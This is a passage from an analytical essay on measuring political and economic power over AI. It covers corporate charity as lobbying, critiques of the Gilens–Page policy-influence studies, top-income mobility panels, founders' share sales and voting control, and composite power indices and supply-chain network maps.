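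Agenda-setting happens earlier, when someone decides which proposals get a hearing. If a legislator drops an AI bill for fear of a super PAC, there is no vote to study, a difficulty Bachrach and Baratz raised in the 1960s. White thinks much of Fairshake's power in Congress depended on such fear, and that its losses have reduced that fear. Campaign Legal Center, by contrast, argues that the AI industry's gifts to President Trump's inauguration brought clear policy benefits. Favourable decisions after a gift are consistent with that, but an administration that already wanted fast AI development might have made them without the gifts. Separating the two explanations would require evidence of proposals that officials abandoned or revived after the money arrived.

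Charity can serve the same purposes but is harder to spot. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and Trebbi, 2020) tracked grants from the foundations of large American companies. When a representative joined a congressional committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in the representative's district. When a representative left Congress, giving to the district fell for a while. Open political contributions followed a similar pattern. The paper estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is 2.5 times companies' yearly contributions through political action committees and about 35% of federal lobbying spending.

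This is good evidence of what companies were trying to do, because a charity's needs don't change when its representative changes committees. It doesn't show that the representatives did anything in return. *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by the same four researchers and Brad Hackinen, comes closer to showing an effect. After a company's foundation gave to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same proposed federal regulations as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' did. A regulator could easily mistake such comments for independent support. Regulators' discussion of the final rule was also closer to the company's comments when its grantees had commented too.

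Nobody has shown a pattern like this in the OpenAI Foundation's grants. It is still fair to ask whether one exists, because OpenAI launched its first $50 million fund for local non-profits in 2025, while it needed California's attorney general not to object to its restructuring. The second fund supports organisations in 35 states and Washington, D.C. Two rounds are too few to compare a district's grants before and after its representative changes committees, but the foundation has published the grantees' names, so anyone can start tracking them.

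## Policy studies: does income stand in for political influence?

Policy studies compare what people at different incomes want with what the government later does, rather than tracking campaign donations. Their most famous finding is that economic elites shape American policy while average citizens hardly affect it. Several news reports took this as evidence that the United States is an oligarchy, a conclusion the researchers had not drawn. The finding would matter a good deal for AI if it applied to the people who own or run AI companies, but the "elites" in the data are much less wealthy.

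### Whose support predicts a new law

The standard design uses national surveys that asked whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy, such as a fence along the whole Mexican border. For each question, the researcher estimates how support varied with income, including the level of support at chosen points such as the 50th percentile (the median income). The researcher then checks whether the government made the change within four years. Because laws pass or fail for many reasons, the researcher compares hundreds of proposals to see at which income levels support goes with a higher chance of adoption.

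The political scientist Martin Gilens collected nearly 2,000 such questions. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page analysed 1,779 of them, from 1981 to 2002. The government adopted 588 of the proposals, or 33%. Gilens and Page also scored each proposal by the positions of prominent interest groups, and estimated this model:

adoption = a + b₁ × middle + b₂ × affluent + b₃ × interest groups + chance

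Adoption is 1 if the change happened and 0 if it didn't. "Middle" and "affluent" are the levels of support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles, each converted to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Each coefficient b measures how steeply the chance of adoption rises with one group's support while the other two predictors stay the same. Bashir (2015) reprints the estimates in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*.

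| Predictor | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with all three in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (50th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Middle-income support predicts policy adoption fairly well on its own. When the model includes the other two predictors, the coefficient for middle-income support drops almost to zero and loses statistical significance, while the other two coefficients barely change. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

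Together, the three predictors explained only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes. The coefficients could still be correct, but such a low figure fits poorly with the idea that any group in the model dominates. In the same data, Bashir found that policy changed 23% of the time when neither income group favoured the change. When at least 80% of the affluent wanted a change, they got it 52% of the time, compared with 47% for the middle group at the same level of support.

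### An elite of schoolteachers

The 90th percentile of household income in the United States was about $155,400 in 2022. Enns (2026) points out in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research* that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, can earn that much together.

Gilens and Page knew of this limitation. They later wrote that they suspected a tiny group of multimillionaires and billionaires of wielding much of the influence they had detected. In *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens (2012) had also noted that the rich may differ from the affluent on corporate regulation and taxes on investment income, which technology founders presumably care about. If the suspicion is right, the study could have detected the influence of the very rich only if the affluent shared most of their opinions.

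In 2011, Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright surveyed around a hundred wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose average wealth was about $14 million, to test how far the very rich differ from everyone else. The Society Pages, a sociology website, reports that 17% of them thought the government should reduce inequality by redistributing wealth, compared with 53% of the general public. The wealthy generally opposed regulating Wall Street firms, oil companies and big corporations, while the public favoured it. In their own brief for The Society Pages, the researchers report that two-thirds of the wealthy respondents had given money to politics, an average of $4,633. They also say that their data do not prove that the wealthy cause unpopular policies.

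A sample of that size has a margin of error of seven or eight points on the 17% figure, far too small to explain the 36-point gap. Other limits matter more. Page and Bartels (2013), in *The 1% aren't like the rest of us*, acknowledge that all respondents came from one metropolitan area. Those with $40 million or more differed even more from the public, but half the sample had less than $7.5 million, so that comparison probably involves only a handful of people.

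In a supplement to the 2026 article, Enns compared the wealthy with the public on 66 policy questions from the survey and found a correlation of 0.67. In Gilens's data, the correlation between the middle and the affluent is 0.94. Taken together, these two numbers limit how closely the affluent can resemble the wealthy. The highest correlation between them that is mathematically possible is:

0.94 × 0.67 + √((1 − 0.94²) × (1 − 0.67²)) ≈ 0.88

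The affluent must therefore be more like the middle than like the multimillionaires. The ceiling of 0.88 is rough because the two correlations come from different sets of questions, but the affluent would be a poor proxy for the multimillionaires even if the ceiling were somewhat higher.

At November's closing price, each Anthropic founder's 240 million shares were worth about $21 billion, roughly 1,500 times the average wealth in the Chicago survey. In the interview *A Welcome New Twist on America's Tax Future*, Page explains that researchers can't expect half an hour of Bill Gates's time, so they instead collect the public statements and recorded actions of the 100 wealthiest American billionaires. Researchers using this method can find an open campaign against a tax, but they will miss a private call to a senator.

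### When everyone wants the same thing

People at different incomes mostly agree, which is another problem that better data on the rich would not solve. In 2008 Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien argued that policy would be essentially the same whichever income group politicians followed. Gilens replied in *Preference Gaps and Inequality in Representation* with a larger and more varied set of policies, in which differences between income groups were much bigger and more common.

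How often the groups disagree depends on which groups are compared and how disagreement is defined. Support among the affluent and the poor (the 10th income percentile) differed by more than ten percentage points on 723 of the 1,779 proposals, or 41%. But majorities of the middle-income and affluent groups took opposite sides on only about 10%. If 60% of one group and 75% of another support a proposal, they disagree by the first definition but not by the second.

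To see how this affects the evidence, suppose middle-income people and the rich agree on 90 of 100 policies and disagree on the other 10. The table shows how many policies each group gets its way on, and what would happen if middle-income people changed their minds about one policy.

| What officials do | Middle gets its way | Rich get their way | If the middle changed its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
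| Follow the rich | 90 | 100 | Nothing changes |
| Follow the middle | 100 | 90 | The outcome changes |
| Follow both when they agree and toss a coin when they don't | 95 on average | 95 on average | The outcome changes half the time |
| Follow their own views, which happen to match both groups on the 90 and each group on five of the ten | 95 | 95 | Nothing changes |

When officials follow only the rich, the middle has no influence but still gets its way nine times in ten. The two bottom rows have the same success rates, even though the middle has influence in only one of them, so success rates can't distinguish the two cases. Dahl's measure would, because it compares what happens with and without the group's action.

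Enns called this kind of success "coincidental representation" in 2015 and used it to explain why middle-income voters don't revolt. If policy usually matches what they want, they may not notice or care whom politicians are listening to. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, accepted that the groups often agree, but argued that influencing a policy is different from happening to like it. Ordinary citizens who get what they want may be "coincident beneficiaries" of policies that others secured.

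Gilens also found that the affluent were twice as likely as middle-income people to get policies they strongly favoured. Enns answered that this comparison covered only about 5% of the proposals, and that equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes in more than two decades. That is a fair answer about how often middle-income people lose, but it doesn't settle who has influence. Those 20 outcomes could matter a great deal if they included the minimum wage or trade policy.

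### The 185 disagreements

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found 185 proposals on which a majority of the middle and a majority of the rich (still defined as the 90th percentile) took opposite sides. The rich got their way on 53% of these proposals and the middle on 47%.

This result looks close to a tie. With 185 cases, the 95% interval for the rich group's success rate runs from about 46% to 60%, so the data are consistent with anything from a small disadvantage for the rich to a clear advantage. They rule out the popular claim that the rich almost always win when the groups disagree.

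A tie in the score may still hide unequal influence, because most proposals fail. Bashir notes that average citizens more often support the status quo when the two groups disagree, which gives them a head start. Suppose, for illustration, that the middle opposed change in 110 of the 185 cases and the rich opposed it in the other 75. If neither group had any influence and a third of all proposals passed, the expected number of wins for the middle would be:

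110 × ⅔ + 75 × ⅓ ≈ 98

That is 53% of the cases. If the middle actually won only 47%, something pushed outcomes towards the side the rich were on, but it was not necessarily the rich. The neutral benchmark therefore depends on how often each group was defending existing policy, and it may not be 50–50.

### A coefficient that depends on its correction

Gilens and Page estimated the influence of both groups in one model rather than counting wins. The two groups' preferences have a correlation of 0.94, which makes their effects hard to separate. An ordinary regression gave a coefficient of −0.93 for average citizens and 1.66 for the affluent. Taken literally, the negative coefficient means that greater support from average citizens would make a policy less likely to pass. Gilens and Page called these estimates implausible and attributed them to errors shared by the groups' survey answers. For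 example, a loaded phrase in a question could raise support at every income level.

They estimated the size of this shared error by comparing differently worded questions on the same subject in the same year, and concluded that it accounted for 17% of the covariance between the two groups' support (how much their support rises and falls together). Removing it cut the correlation to 0.78 and produced the published coefficients of 0.03 and 0.76.

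The near-zero estimate therefore depends heavily on the 17% figure. Enns argues that this figure is too high, because some of the differences between questions must reflect sampling error or real changes of opinion. For example, people may sincerely support making privacy violations a crime and oppose putting companies out of business for them. Enns reran a version of the model that had three income groups, using 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections. More than half of the combinations gave either a significant positive effect for a lower-income group or a significant negative effect of the kind Gilens had called implausible.

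This is strong evidence that the model is fragile, but it is not evidence that the middle has more influence than Gilens and Page reported, because a smaller correction could easily move the estimate back towards −0.93.

Bashir tested the method on simulated data in which the true coefficients were known. With the coefficient set at 0.76 for the affluent and about 0.4 for the middle, the method still estimated essentially no influence for the middle in more than 20% of trials. A true value of 0.41 for the middle was about 40% as likely as a true value of 0.03 to produce the published result. If the simulation is sound, the published result therefore favours "almost none" over "more than half as much as the affluent" by odds of only about 2.5 to 1. Gilens contested the simulation in *Simulating Representation: The Devil's in the Detail* (2016). High correlation between predictors normally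 makes estimates noisy in both directions, so a reasonable reading is that Bashir showed the 0.03 estimate could be badly wrong, but not that it is.

### Two rising lines that make a flat one

Gilens also had evidence that didn't need the correction. Among the 723 proposals on which the affluent and the poor differed by more than ten points, he found a coefficient of 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. For years this looked like independent confirmation.

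Enns argues that the choice of proposals created the contrast through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data vanishes when the parts are combined. The table below uses invented numbers to show the chance of adoption at three levels of support among the poor.

| | 20% of the poor in favour | 40% in favour | 60% in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies the rich like more than the poor do | 30% | 40% | – |
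| Policies the rich like less than the poor do | – | 20% | 30% |
| All policies (average) | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the upper two rows, another 20 points of support among the poor raises the chance of adoption by 10 points. In the bottom row the line is flat, so the poor seem to have no influence. It is flat because policies that the rich like more pass more often but tend to have less support among the poor. If the rich are always 20 points away from the poor, the same numbers rise from 20% to 40% when plotted against the rich group's support, so only the poor appear powerless.

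To check whether this could happen in Gilens's data, Enns simulated outcomes that responded equally to both groups, with a true coefficient of 0.164 for each. Gilens's method gave coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent in the simulated data, almost exactly what he had found in the real data. When Enns allowed for the higher passage rate of policies that the affluent liked more, the coefficients in the real data were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

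Enns also shows that this doesn't mean politicians listen to both groups equally. In simulations where only the affluent influenced policy, a method that removes the paradox still gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31, because the two groups' opinions are too similar, even on the policies where they differ most. Gilens's data therefore can't establish whether politicians ignore the poor.

Enns then treated the public as one group and found that its opinions predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups did. This supports the claim that public opinion matters, but it doesn't show which part of the public matters, because the public's opinions have a correlation of 0.95 with those of the affluent. Bartels (2017), in *Political Inequality in Affluent Democracies*, criticizes earlier research on the same grounds, arguing that strong effects of overall public opinion can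 hide severe inequalities.

### What is left of "rich people rule"

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires …"*, asked Enns how much this changes. Policies still pass more often when the affluent like them more than the poor do, which sounds close to what most people took from Gilens. Enns's estimate implies that, at a given level of support among the poor, those policies have about three times the odds of being adopted.

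Enns gave two reasons for not calling this an advantage for the affluent. First, it applies even to policies they dislike. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor wanted to cut Medicare spending by $700 million, so the cut counts as a policy the affluent "liked more". A better chance of passing it hardly helps them when 83% of them didn't support it. Second, no politician has the data to compare support at the 10th and 90th percentiles and act on the difference. Something else must explain the pattern, plausibly business lobbies or the very rich.

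Gelman and Enns both expect influence to rise a good deal between the 90th percentile of income and the very top. They agree that the famous studies provide no evidence of this, because the data don't include people at the very top. Evidence for the power of billionaires has to come from other work, such as the experiments on donors and access to Congress. Gelman and Enns differ on how much the political conclusions change. Gelman suggests that people always understood "politicians listen to rich people, not you" as a relative claim, while Enns thinks many journalists took it literally.

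Studies of other countries don't settle the matter. In a systematic review, *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, Elkjær and Klitgaard report that published differences between income groups are weaker in the United States than in other developed democracies, even though private money plays a larger part in American campaigns than in most of Europe. Money may matter less than people think, or it may work in ways that opinion surveys don't capture. The methods may also be at fault, since several of the European studies use the same kind of preference gaps as Gilens and could have the same flaw.

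### From income classes to named people

At best, this kind of research could show that policy follows the opinions of one income class more closely than another's. It can't identify who controls frontier AI, because more than ten million American households are above the 90th percentile of income, and nearly all of them have no say in what OpenAI or Google trains next.

People who have a say often got it from something other than income. The defence secretary could sanction Anthropic because of his office, and he will lose that power when he leaves it, however much he earns afterwards. Anthropic's trustees choose most of its directors without any claim on its profits, and a founder could fall far down the wealth rankings and still help to decide how the founders vote. OpenAI's employees had leverage over its board in 2023 because of their expertise, which equally well-paid people in other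 fields would have lacked. The managers who allocate TSMC's packaging capacity would not appear in an American income survey.

Researchers could still use the standard design to ask whether AI policy follows richer citizens more than poorer ones, but they would need a great many proposals. If middle-income and affluent citizens took opposite sides as rarely as they did between 1981 and 2002, 50 AI proposals would produce about five disagreements. If each side were equally likely to win, the affluent would still win all five about 3% of the time, and four wins out of five could easily happen by chance.

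The design also covers only proposals that pollsters asked about. Bachrach and Baratz's objection applies here, because an actor who keeps an idea out of public debate also keeps it out of the survey. Many important decisions about AI, such as whether a developer releases a model or which customer a chip supplier serves first, never become government proposals, and pollsters usually don't ask about them.

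## Income panels: how long people stay at the top

Policy studies compare income classes, but the people in a class change from year to year. Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) compares two societies with the same distribution of annual income. Families constantly change places in the first, while each family keeps its position year after year in the second. Friedman considered the second society more unequal.

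The top 1% could receive a fifth of all income every year whether its members stayed the same or kept changing. Claims about lasting power depend on which is true, and only panel data, which track the same people over time, can show it.

### Two people who trade places

Anthony Shorrocks (1978), in *Income Stability in the United States*, put Friedman's idea into numbers. The Shorrocks index compares inequality in people's incomes over several years with inequality within single years:

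R = inequality of multi-year incomes ÷ average single-year inequality

M = 1 − R

R measures rigidity and M measures mobility. The average gives more weight to years in which total income was higher. The inequality measure is often the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has it all. For two people, it is the gap between their incomes divided by twice their total income.

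Suppose one person earns $90,000 and the other $10,000, so the Gini is 80 ÷ 200 = 0.4 in any single year.

| Over two years | Average incomes | Gini of the averages | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They swap incomes | $50,000 and $50,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| They keep their incomes | $90,000 and $10,000 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

M depends on the length of the panel. If the first pair swap again in a third year, their averages are about $63,000 and $37,000, and M drops from 1 to two-thirds. M also doesn't measure how large the income gaps are. Two people who always earn $51,000 and $49,000 have an M of 0, the same as the pair in the second row.

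Shorrocks calculated the index for the earnings of American men from 1967 to 1975. For men over 30, the Gini for nine-year earnings was only about 8% below the average annual Gini. For men in their twenties it was 16% below, because young men's earnings change a lot as they settle into careers.

The index can also help separate good and bad years from lasting changes of position. If people's incomes only fluctuate around a fixed level, averaging over m years achieves a fraction 1 − 1/m of the largest reduction in inequality that averaging can produce. Two years would achieve half of it and nine years eight-ninths, so the two-year effect should be more than half the nine-year effect. Shorrocks derived this for an inequality measure that is especially sensitive to high incomes. By that measure, two-year averaging lowered inequality among men in their thirties by 5% and nine-year averaging lowered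 it by 20%. The two-year effect was only a quarter of the nine-year effect, so some of these men must have moved up or down permanently.

### Leaving the top 1%

American tax records now let researchers follow the very rich for much longer. In *Income Mobility of the Top One Percent*, Splinter and Larrimore (2026) used panels of tax returns from 1971 to 1975 and from 1979 to 2022. On average, 31% of people in the top 1% were no longer there after one year, and 63% after ten years. The ten-year figure was 76% for the top 0.1% and 82% for the top 0.001%.

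Someone just above the threshold can drop out of the top 1% if their income falls by a few thousand dollars, but many people fell much further. After ten years, 56% had real incomes at least a quarter lower, and 30% were outside the top tenth. About a fifth of those who had left the top 1% by then had stopped working, often because they had retired.

These rates are still far from a random shuffle, in which 99% of the group would be gone after ten years. They also don't fit a top 1% in which everyone is equally likely to leave. If 31% left each year and nobody came back, the fraction remaining after ten years would be:

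0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

The actual fraction was 37%, so the group must contain a core of people who stay for years or keep returning, as well as many who pass through quickly.

Many more people reach the top at some point than are there in any one year. *The Life Course Dynamics of Affluence* (Hirschl and Rank, 2015) uses a survey that followed American families from 1968 to 2011. It estimates that 11.1% of people spend at least one year in the top 1% between the ages of 25 and 60, while only 0.6% spend ten years in a row there. The first figure would be 1% if the same people stayed at the top every year, and about 30% (1 − 0.99³⁶) if chance picked a new top 1% each year.

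The 11.1% estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 19%. Some of the movement is also due to ageing, because people are most likely to reach the top 1% between 45 and 54. If newly senior surgeons replaced retiring ones, for example, there would be plenty of turnover even if the same kind of people always ended up rich.

### The 400 highest incomes

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) counted how often the same taxpayers appeared among the country's 400 highest incomes each year. Its report, *The 400 Individual Income Tax Returns Reporting the Largest Adjusted Gross Incomes*, covers 1992 to 2013, or 22 × 400 = 8,800 places on the list. The last column below is the number of taxpayers times their years on the list, except in the bottom row, which gets the remaining places.

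| Years in the top 400 | Taxpayers | Places they filled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,213 | 3,213 |
| 2 to 9 | 1,132 | 3,831 |
| 10 or more | 129 | 1,756 |
| Total | 4,474 | 8,800 |

People who appeared once make up 72% of the names but filled only 37% of the places. The 129 regulars are 3% of the names but filled 20% of the places, so about 80 of the 400 people in a typical year were regulars. Depending on which percentage is quoted, the top can look fluid (72%) or entrenched (20%). Places are the better measure of who is at the top at a given time.

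The count also understates how long some people stayed at the top, because a person who was on the list from 1985 to 1992 appears in it only once. The IRS ended the series after tax year 2014, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Frequency of Appearing in the Top 400 AGI*, so nobody can extend the count to the AI boom.

### One sale, one very good year

Much of the turnover at the top comes from the way tax returns record investment gains. A rise in the value of shares generally counts as income only when the owner sells them. Suppose an entrepreneur has a salary of $1 million and owns shares worth $1 billion that cost almost nothing. If the entrepreneur sells $150 million of them in one year, reported income jumps to about $151 million, then falls back to $1 million the year after. An income panel would record that rise and fall, even though the entrepreneur still has more than $950 million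 in shares and cash after federal tax.

Sales of assets provided 73% of the top 400's income in 1999 and 52% in 2013, when wages provided only 8%. Owners can choose when to sell, and many probably sold in 2012, before the top federal tax rate on capital gains rose in January 2013. The income needed to enter the top 400 fell from $140 million in 2012 to $100 million in 2013.

In the tax panels, the income of people in the top 0.1% had on average doubled over the previous three years, and it halved over the next three. Not all of these spikes came from selling shares. Splinter and Larrimore found that capital gains were the largest source of variation in top incomes in the decade to 2021, but about two-thirds of the increase in variation since the 1980s came from partnerships and other businesses whose profits go straight onto the owner's tax return. An owner whose business profits collapse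 is worse off, unlike an entrepreneur whose income falls only because a one-time share sale is over.

Splinter and Larrimore also used a broader measure of income, which replaces gains from asset sales with each owner's portion of the profits that companies keep and adds some other untaxed income. With this measure, the gap between annual and multi-year top shares was about a third smaller. A good part of the apparent mobility at the top therefore reflects when people sold assets and what the tax system counts as income.

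### A lower level and a rising trend

Averaging incomes over many years smooths out spikes. In recent data, using 21-year averages instead of annual figures lowers the top 1%'s share of income by 12%, the top 0.1%'s by 21%, the top 0.01%'s by about 30% and the top 0.001%'s by about 40%. These figures are the best evidence for the claim that annual data exaggerate lasting inequality, because they come from large samples of tax returns and the effect is greatest among the very rich.

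Most of the rise in top income shares remains when incomes are averaged over 11 years. Between the 11-year periods centred on 1989 and 2017, the top 1%'s annual share rose by 9 percentage points, while its share of 11-year incomes rose by about 7.6 points. Greater income variability accounts for the other 1.4 points, or about 16% of the rise, which is slightly more than the percentage by which averaging lowers the share itself.

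Wage records support the same conclusion. Kopczuk, Saez and Song (2008), in *Earnings Inequality and Mobility in the United States*, used Social Security data to follow American workers in commerce and industry from 1937 to 2004. The top 1%'s share of annual earnings doubled from 6.5% in 1978 to 13% in 2004, and its share of five-year earnings rose just as strongly. The chance of staying in the top 1% showed no trend, which suggests that the rise did not come from bonuses and stock options giving different people a huge payout each year. Among all workers, the Shorrocks index M for five-year earnings, a measure of mobility, fell from 0.055 in the early 1970s to 0.033 in 2004. In the published version, Kopczuk, Saez and Song (2010) attribute nearly all the growth in the variance of earnings since 1970 to lasting differences between people.

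Splinter and Larrimore object that studies of this kind leave out many of the people whose incomes change most. Kopczuk and colleagues' five-year sample requires earnings above a minimum in every year, so it excludes a worker who is unemployed for one of those years. This is a good objection, and it means M is probably too low. But Splinter and Larrimore kept many people with gaps in their tax records and still found that most of the increase at the top remained after averaging. So researchers who disagree about how much mobility there is still agree that the long-run share of the top 1% rose. They agree less about how much it rose, and the rise is less steep with the broader measure of income.

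### Moving up within a career and between generations

These panels follow adults through part of their working lives. Other research compares children with their parents, by rank or by income in dollars. Three invented societies, each with two families, show how a society can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Each pair of numbers is a person's annual income, in thousands of dollars, early and late in their career.

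| Society | Family X: parent, then child | Family Y: parent, then child | Mobility within a career (M) | Do the families change rank? | Children who out-earn their parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 20, 20, then 40, 40 | 60, 60, then 120, 120 | 0 | No | Both |
| Reversing | 20, 20, then 60, 60 | 60, 60, then 20, 20 | 0 | Yes | One |
| Shuffling | 20, 50, then 20, 50 | 60, 40, then 60, 40 | 0.4 | No | Neither |

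In the growing society, everyone earns more than their parents did, but nobody's income rank changes. In the shuffling society, people overtake each other in mid-career, but Family Y still earns more over a lifetime in both generations.

In real US data, too, the answer depends on the measure. Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2014), in *Is the United States Still a Land of Opportunity?*, used tax records to compare children's income ranks with their parents'. A child from the poorest fifth of families had an 8.4% chance of reaching the top fifth by age 26 if born in 1971, and a 9% chance if born in 1986. If parents' income made no difference, the chance would be 20%. Mobility between ranks was therefore low but steady, while the income gaps between ranks grew.

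The same data can therefore support three conclusions about mobility. Mobility is unchanged if it means the chance of moving from the bottom fifth to the top. It has risen if it means a poor child's chance of earning a fixed high income, such as $100,000, because top incomes have grown. It has fallen if it means how little a child's expected income depends on the parents' position, because the same gap between parents' positions now leads to a larger dollar gap between their children's expected incomes.

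Mobility looks much worse when measured by income growth between generations. Chetty, Grusky and colleagues (2017), in *The fading American dream*, estimated that 92% of children born in 1940 earned more at about age 30 than their parents had at a similar age, after inflation. For those born in 1984 it was 50%. No records link most of the older children to their parents, so the researchers had to assume that the relationship between parents' and children's income ranks had stayed the same over time. They tried every plausible alternative and got 84% to 98% for the 1940 group, so the assumption can't explain the fall.

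They also estimated that 62% of the children born in 1980 would have out-earned their parents if the economy had grown as fast as it did for the 1940 group, but with today's distribution. If actual growth had been spread across incomes as it was for the 1940 group, the share would have been 80%. How widely growth is shared therefore mattered more than how fast the economy grew.

This research covers ordinary families and provides little evidence about dynasties. The top fifth of American incomes includes tens of millions of people, so the chance of reaching it could stay stable with almost any degree of inheritance among the few who own large companies.

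### A founder who sells 1%

A stock listing can produce the same brief spike in an AI founder's income. Suppose an Anthropic founder with a $1 million salary sells 1% of their about 240 million ordinary shares in some year after the listing, at the 20 November price of $88.91. The table keeps the price fixed and treats the whole sale as a gain.

| | Income | Value of remaining shares | Founders' joint share of the general vote |
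|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the sale | $1 million | $21.3 billion | 50.1% |
| Year of the sale | $214 million | $21.1 billion | 50.1% |
| Year after | $1 million | $21.1 billion | 50.1% |

The threshold for the top 400 was $127 million in 2014, the last year for which the IRS published a figure. At that threshold, the founder in the table would enter the list for one year and leave it the next, and a researcher would count one more person who briefly reached the top. But the founder would have kept 99% of the shares and the same say in how the founders vote. Employees who exercise stock options after a listing can have a similar spike in income, because the profit counts as wages.

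A wealth panel would show that the sale hardly changed the seller's wealth, but only if it recorded each person's actual holdings every year at market prices. Splinter and Larrimore instead estimate wealth from the income it produces. They allocate company shares 90% by dividends and 10% by capital gains, so a founder whose company pays no dividends would seem to own almost no shares until selling some. For the population as a whole, their estimates suggest that top wealth is steadier than top income. Averaging over 21 years lowers the top 1%'s share of wealth by about 9%, compared with about 15% for its share of income.

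Even a perfect wealth panel could mislead about control. If Anthropic's share price halved, each founder would lose more than $10 billion but keep the same number of votes. A panel of voting stock would record how many votes each holder could cast each year, on which questions, and what would make them lose those votes. Such a panel is easier to build once a company is listed, because public companies in the United States have to report the voting power of their directors and largest shareholders.

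It would also distinguish between sales that look alike on a tax return. If Mark Zuckerberg sold a third of his ten-vote shares in Meta, he would have a huge income that year, and his share of the votes would fall from 61% to just under 50%. An Anthropic founder who sold a third of their shares would also have a huge income, but the seven founders would keep their majority.

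## Composite indices and network maps

Votes, chips, revenue and donations are measured in different units, and an actor can have a lot of one and little of another. A composite index combines such quantities into one score. A network map records which organisations supply, fund or own which others. Researchers have proposed an index of power in AI and built a map of the industry, but so far only the map contains data.

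### An index without numbers

The AI Power Disparity Index, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, starts with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It treats power as a relation between two actors, so a company could have a lot of power over universities and little over its regulator. Six entries describe each relation:

power of A over B = (bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

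The first four come from Dahl, and "degree" is his M, the change in the probability that B does something. The costs are less clear, because the paper describes B's cost in one place as the cost of complying with A and in another as the cost of refusing. A higher cost of refusing makes B more likely to give in, while a higher cost of complying makes B more likely to resist.

Kim and colleagues suggest some possible entries. A technology company's bases include data, money and compute, and a government's means include passing laws. The number of press releases could indicate how actively an organisation tries to set the political agenda, though they concede that it wouldn't show whether the agenda changed. They leave the final choice of indicators to a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of the responses and repeat the process until their answers settle.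 The experts would also decide which actors to include and whether scores on different dimensions can be compared, with weighting left to a later stage.

The paper contains no measurements, and its diagram of arrows between the groups is only an illustration. Filling in the index would be a large job. Four groups have 12 one-way relations between them, and at six entries per relation that makes 72 entries. If the technology sector became ten separate actors, as the paper suggests it might, there would be 156 relations and 936 entries.

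The paper concludes that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, citing cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the spread of capable models. These are all changes in the bases of power, and cheaper hardware helps universities too. The conclusion may well be right, but it assumes that more resources bring more power, which the other five entries are meant to check.

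### A ranking that depends on the weights

Kim and colleagues warn against describing an actor's total power with one number, but their framework allows for adding the dimensions together, and anyone who wants a ranking will have to. The simplest version has two dimensions:

score = w × resources + (1 − w) × control rights

Suppose an index covers one AI developer and one government agency. On each dimension, the stronger actor scores 100 and the other gets a percentage of that.

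| | Developer | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | 100 | 40 |
| Control rights | 50 | 100 |
| Score with equal weights (w = 0.5) | **75** | 70 |
| Score with w = 0.4 | 70 | **76** |
| Score with equal weights, after a cloud company with twice the developer's resources joins the index | 50 | **60** |

The developer leads if w is above 5/11, or about 0.45, and the agency leads if w is below it. Equal weights are as much a choice as any others. In the last row, the ranking reverses though the weights and both actors are unchanged. The cloud company now sets the score of 100 for resources, which halves the other two actors' resource scores and takes more points from the developer than from the agency.

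Adding scores also lets one strength make up for the absence of another. An actor that scores 100 for resources and zero for the means to use them would get 50 in an equally weighted average. Multiplying the two scores would give zero, which is closer to Dahl's view that resources do nothing until an actor exploits them.

The handbook on composite indicators that Kim and colleagues follow includes a test of how sensitive the results are to such choices. An honest report on the invented pair would state that the developer leads only if resources get more than about 45% of the weight.

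### Thirteen thousand documents about AI companies

Cen and colleagues built their November 2026 map of the AI supply chain from public documents. They began with 36 developers of large models and searched Google for each one's partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract pairs of related organisations from more than 13,000 pages, along with the type and direction of each relationship. When the researchers checked 50 entries by hand, they confirmed 45 in full, found one mistake and could not verify the other four.

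The table covers established relationships between companies.

| Relationships | Companies | Held by the top 10% | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 86% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 73% | 0.012 | 83.1 |

The 80% figure covers about 368 companies, a tenth of the 3,677, rather than a few giants. The percentage would also rise if the search found more obscure firms, because the top tenth would then include more companies.

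Compute and hardware have the highest HHI in the table, but at 0.054 it is far below the usual threshold for even a moderately concentrated market. In Akimitsu's figures for AI chips, the leading firm's share alone adds about 0.74 to the HHI. The compute category is broader than chips, but much of the gap arises because the map counts relationships regardless of their size, so a $10 billion chip order and a $100 million one each count once. Suppose five suppliers have four customers each. Counted by relationships, each supplier has a fifth of the market and the HHI is 0.20. If one supplier's customers pay $10 billion each and everyone else's pay $100 million, that supplier takes 96% of the money and the HHI is 0.92. Cen and colleagues themselves expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

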